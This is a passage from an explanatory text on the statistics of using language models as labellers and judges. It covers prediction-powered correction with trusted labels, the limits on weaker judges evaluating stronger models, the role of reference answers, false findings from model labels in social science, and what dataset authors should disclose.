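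A user who knows both error rates can remove the bias with the correction for noisy counts described earlier, which here gives (0.30 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.20. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds a judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate, and has a version for judges that are more reliable on some outputs than on others. The weakness is that error rates measured on one set of items may not hold on another.

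### Correcting the average with a few trusted labels

A user can avoid that assumption by getting trusted labels for a random sample of the items in question. Suppose there are n such items and N others that have only model labels. As before, Y is the true label and L the model's label, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prediction-powered estimate is

(mean of L over the N items) + (mean of Y − L over the n trusted items).

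*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) credits the method to Angelopoulos and co-authors, who named it prediction-powered inference in 2023. It also notes that Chaganty and co-authors had proposed an equivalent method in 2018.

In a typical sample of 200 chatbot answers, 40 are faulty and the model marks 60 as faulty. The mean correction is (40 − 60)/200, or −10 percentage points, which lowers the model's 30% to 20%. The estimate is right on average however bad the labeller is, because the average of L is added once and subtracted once.

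The quality of the labeller affects the precision. The variance of the estimate is

Var(L)/N + Var(Y − L)/n.

Model labels are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term is small if the model is nearly always right. In the example, Var(Y − L) is 0.13, compared with 0.16 for Y alone, so the model labels help a little. If the model's labels were coin tosses, Var(Y − L) would be 0.41, and the user would get a much more precise estimate by ignoring them.

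The user can prevent this by giving the model labels a weight λ. The estimate becomes

(mean of Y on trusted items) + λ × (mean of L on the other items − mean of L on trusted items).

When N is very large, its variance is Var(Y − λL)/n, which expands to

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, L) + λ² Var(L)]/n.

This is smallest at λ = Cov(Y, L)/Var(L). Substituting that value gives

Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n,

where ρ is now the correlation between the model's labels and the true ones, not between two labellers' errors. The trusted labels alone would have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the model labels make each trusted label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels.

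- If ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1.33, and 750 trusted labels do the work of 1,000.
- If ρ = 0.9, the factor is 5.26, and 190 are enough.

When the classes are balanced and the error rates are equal, ρ equals 2α − 1, so these correlations correspond to labellers that are 75% and 95% accurate. The chatbot labeller has ρ = 0.65 and a factor of 1.75. With 200 trusted labels, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points without the model, 2.5 with the unweighted correction and 2.1 with the best weight.

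A labeller that is always wrong has ρ = −1. Its best weight is −1, which reverses its labels, so the trusted sample also shows whether the labels are swapped. But unless the correlation is perfect, the gain from model labels is limited. At ρ = 0.5, an estimate from 750 trusted labels and a billion model labels is no more precise than one from 1,000 trusted labels alone.

The correction can make results look much less precise, because the earlier precision was false. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, reanalyses a study of more than 200,000 speeches about immigration in the US Congress. The original researchers had people label the tone of 3,643 passages, trained a classifier on those labels and used it to label the rest. The classifier was about 65% accurate. Using its labels directly exaggerated the difference between the parties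 and gave it a standard error of 0.003. After correction, the standard error was 0.020, nearly seven times as large. Nakamura's own method, which also uses the fact that the human coders saw only the text, reduces the corrected standard error by about a third.

The trusted labels also have to be right. If the company's experts overlook a tenth of the faulty answers, the corrected estimate will approach 18% instead of the true 20%. For the speeches, agreement between coders was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Nakamura's simulations, errors in the human labels caused substantial bias in the standard correction. The proposed remedy is to collect several human labels per item, but this assumes that the coders' errors do not depend on the true label or the content of the text.

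### A judge that is weaker than the model it tests

Developers often use one language model to judge another. They may need a judge most when the tested model is new and possibly better than any model available to judge it.

In that situation the judge's labels can put models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. Model A answers 85% correctly and model B 90%, and both are right wherever the judge is right. If the judge's answers serve as the key, model A scores 95%, because it matches the judge on the 15% of questions that both get wrong. Model B is more accurate but scores only 90%, because it and the judge are both wrong on just 10% of the questions. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge's labels fully reverse the ranking of any set of models that are right wherever the judge is right and on some other items too.

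They also ran a more realistic test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the answer key, the ranking of ten leading models from mid-2024 changed considerably. A simulated judge that was only 60% accurate but made its errors at random kept the ranking almost intact. High agreement with the truth therefore offers little protection against a wrong ranking. A judge that agrees with the true scores 95% of the time could still overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five, so without further assumptions it can only rank models that are more than ten points apart.

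The prediction-powered estimate removes this bias, but Dorner and colleagues show that it saves at most half of the trusted labels if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers are. Under that condition, ρ² is at most 0.5, so 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

For example, suppose the tested model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge gives a wrong verdict on 10 of its answers. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. The calculations below are not from the paper.

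| Answers that the judge marks as wrong | Correct verdicts | ρ² | What 100 trusted labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 90% | 0.44 | 180 |
| 5 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 90% | 0.20 | 125 |
| None | 90% | 0 | 100 |

The top row shows the best the judge can do with ten mistakes. That result gets closer to 200 as wrong answers become rarer, but never reaches it. The other rows show that agreement alone doesn't determine the saving, which may be zero.

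The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- the true score and the judge's score are each simply right or wrong;
- the trusted items are a random sample;
- the estimate must be unbiased and may use only the scores, not the content of the questions;
- the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers.

Given the first three, Dorner and colleagues prove that no other method has a lower variance than the weighted estimate above. They extend the limit to judges that report probabilities, though only for this estimator. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

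The last assumption concerns how hard it is to judge an answer, which is sometimes easier than producing one. On a question with four options, a judge that picks a wrong option will still correctly mark a different wrong option as wrong. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and the limit doesn't apply to them, but it does apply to crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they assess.

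In the experiments, the factor was usually below 2, even where the theorem allowed more. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and was often far below 2 elsewhere. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and human experts as the standard, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. The factor rose when Llama 3.1 405B could report probabilities, slightly exceeding 2 for Llama 3 70B but not for stronger models. Splitting MMLU by subject helped only occasionally. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor was above 2 in 6 of the 57 subjects.

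All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and today's judges are far better. But the limit in the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it tests, so improving both does not remove it.

### Judges without an answer key

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined where judges make mistakes. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The study also used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to these, and people corrected the 15 that were wrong or contained faulty reasoning.

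Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unclear. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges. In one test, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. For reference, it had either no answer, its own answer or one written by a person.

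The table gives the agreement between three of the judges and the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
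| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, the judges were good mainly on questions they could answer themselves. Human references restored most of the lost agreement, so the judges struggled with the other questions mostly because they didn't know the correct answer, not because those questions were harder to mark.

We would expect this from the data-processing inequality. A judge's own answer comes from the judge, so in Shannon's sense it cannot add information about the truth. But it can make information the judge already has easier to use, which may be why it helped on questions the judge could answer. On the others, it gave the judge a wrong answer to compare with.

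A human-written reference gives a judge information from outside the model, and can help a small judge beat a large one. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agreed with the markers better than GPT-4o did without them. A correct reference also helps when a model wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 with no references. With references that people had deliberately made wrong, it was 0.21. Checking a model's answers could therefore replace much of the work of writing references, though Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge favours its own output more strongly when given its own answers as references.

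A judge's error rate depends on how many of the questions it can answer, which a user without an answer key doesn't know. An error rate measured on easy questions will be too low for hard ones. Newer judges would fail fewer of these questions, but developers also keep writing harder tests, so they have to draw the trusted sample from the test they are using.

### False findings from model labels

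Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how replacing human labels with model labels affects hypothesis tests. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts, with at least five versions of the prompt for each task, producing 13 million labels.

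Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than in the other". About half of the groupings were based on information such as the author's party or sex, and the rest on whether a text contained a certain keyword. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with the model labels. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it disagreed with the human-based one on whether the difference between groups was statistically significant or on its direction.

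| Source of labels | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and hypotheses where they don't. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, but its conclusions were wrong nearly a third of the time.

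Random labels hide real differences between groups but rarely create false ones, because their errors are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o created false differences three times as often. One would expect this from a labeller whose error rates differ between groups, like the one that preferred the second chatbot's style.

Some of these conflicts are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model labels give 0.04, the results count as a contradiction even though they are nearly the same. The error rate was highest near the usual threshold of 0.05, where false findings reached almost 70%, but errors remained common far from it. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 40% on average.

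High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk was no lower on tasks where people agreed with each other more. Rewording the prompt made little difference on average. All the factors that Baumann and colleagues examined together explained only 15% of the variation in errors, so a user cannot predict well which conclusions will fail.

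A dishonest researcher could exploit this, because trying 90 combinations of model and prompt takes an afternoon and readers usually see only one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a significant difference. The figure is that high largely because so many combinations were tried. If 90 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false finding, there would be at least one false finding 99% of the time.

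Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using a small set of human labels. Adding model labels without correction left the rate of false findings at 30% or more, whereas using 100 human labels alone reduced it to about 10%. Two methods related to the prediction-powered estimate also reduced false findings, one of them to the intended 5%. But they missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Most of this gap arises because their standard errors reflect the real uncertainty, as with the congressional speeches.

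Using 1,000 human labels alone gave a lower overall risk, about 20%, than any method that added model labels. This is surprising because, in theory, the weighted estimate is never less precise than the trusted labels alone. But that guarantee applies to estimating an average and assumes the best weight, which a user has to estimate from the same small sample. The tested methods estimate regression coefficients and do not all use such a weight, which may explain the gap. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model did reduce the risk.

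### Medicine and low-resource languages

In medicine, the user may be able to get a few expert labels, a rubric based on clinical guidelines, or the patient's later outcome. According to Krumdick and colleagues, Szymanski and co-authors (2025) compared GPT-4's ratings on 25 questions with those of professionals in dietetics and mental health, and found only moderate agreement. The experts' labels were treated as the truth. If each question gives one comparison, agreement on 16 out of 25 would be compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 80%. A sample of that size can reveal a very bad labeller, but it is too small to measure how accurate a fairly good one is.

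Later outcomes are more objective than an expert's opinion, but they are rarely available for a random sample. Suppose a model flags 800 of 10,000 scans as showing a tumour. Doctors biopsy only those 800 patients and find 400 tumours. Another 100 patients have tumours that both the model and the doctors missed, so the true share is 5%. If the hospital uses the biopsies as its trusted sample, the average correction is −50 percentage points, because the model was wrong about half of those patients. The model flagged none of the other 9,200 scans, so the estimated share is 0% − 50% = −50%.

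The result is absurd because the patients with known outcomes are the ones the model flagged. In a real hospital, the two groups would only partly overlap, and the wrong answer might look plausible. The hospital can correct for this by following up a random sample of the other patients. If it checks 920 of the 9,200 and finds 10 tumours, it can estimate that the whole group has 100. Adding the 400 from the flagged group gives an estimated total of 500 tumours, or 5%.

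For a language with few written resources, the prior information is usually a rubric and whatever labels native speakers have time to provide. In de Wynter's West Frisian experiment, which had both, GPT-4.1 was 76.3% accurate on the familiar rubric and 51.5% on the unfamiliar one. If we assume balanced classes and equal error rates, the first figure gives ρ = 0.53, so 500 labels from native speakers combined with unlimited model labels would be as informative as about 690 native-speaker labels alone. The second figure gives ρ = 0.03, so the model labels would add almost nothing.

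A user would not need to know in advance which of these cases applied. Speakers' labels for about 100 randomly chosen items would usually be enough to tell 76% accuracy from 51%, and at 51% the weight λ would shrink towards zero. The user could therefore use the same labels to correct the estimate and to decide whether to rely on the model, but only if a speaker is available.

Speakers can also write or check reference answers. *No Free Labels* suggests this would help most on questions the judge cannot answer, although its questions were in English and about finance and reasoning. A reference answer may show whether a response is factually correct, but probably not whether it sounds natural.

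### What a dataset's authors should disclose

Readers can judge or correct an estimate from model labels only if they know where each label came from. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models for annotation in social science. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 did not address validating the models. Baumann and colleagues ask researchers to report every model, version, prompt and setting they tried, explain how they chose between them, and release the human labels, model labels and code. They also recommend committing to these choices publicly before the analysis.

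The calculations in this section suggest some additions:

- For each item, say whether a person or a model supplied the label, and whether a person checked it.
- Explain how the trusted items were selected. If some items were more likely to be chosen than others, give the probabilities, because a user needs them to correct the estimate.
- Report false positives and false negatives separately for every group that users may want to compare. A single accuracy figure hides the errors that create false differences.
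- Publish the rubric and any reference answers the judge saw, and say who wrote them.
- Describe the people behind the trusted labels, how often they disagreed, and what happened to the items on which they did. Dropping those items makes the remaining ones easier than the task.
- Name the models that the judge and the tested systems are based on, since judges tend to favour output like their own.

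*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses 54 folders of code in its test of code quality, but human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39. The paper discloses this at length and warns that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model. The disclosure also lets a reader calculate that if a judge matched the experts on 12 of their 15 folders, its accuracy would have a standard error of about ten percentage points.
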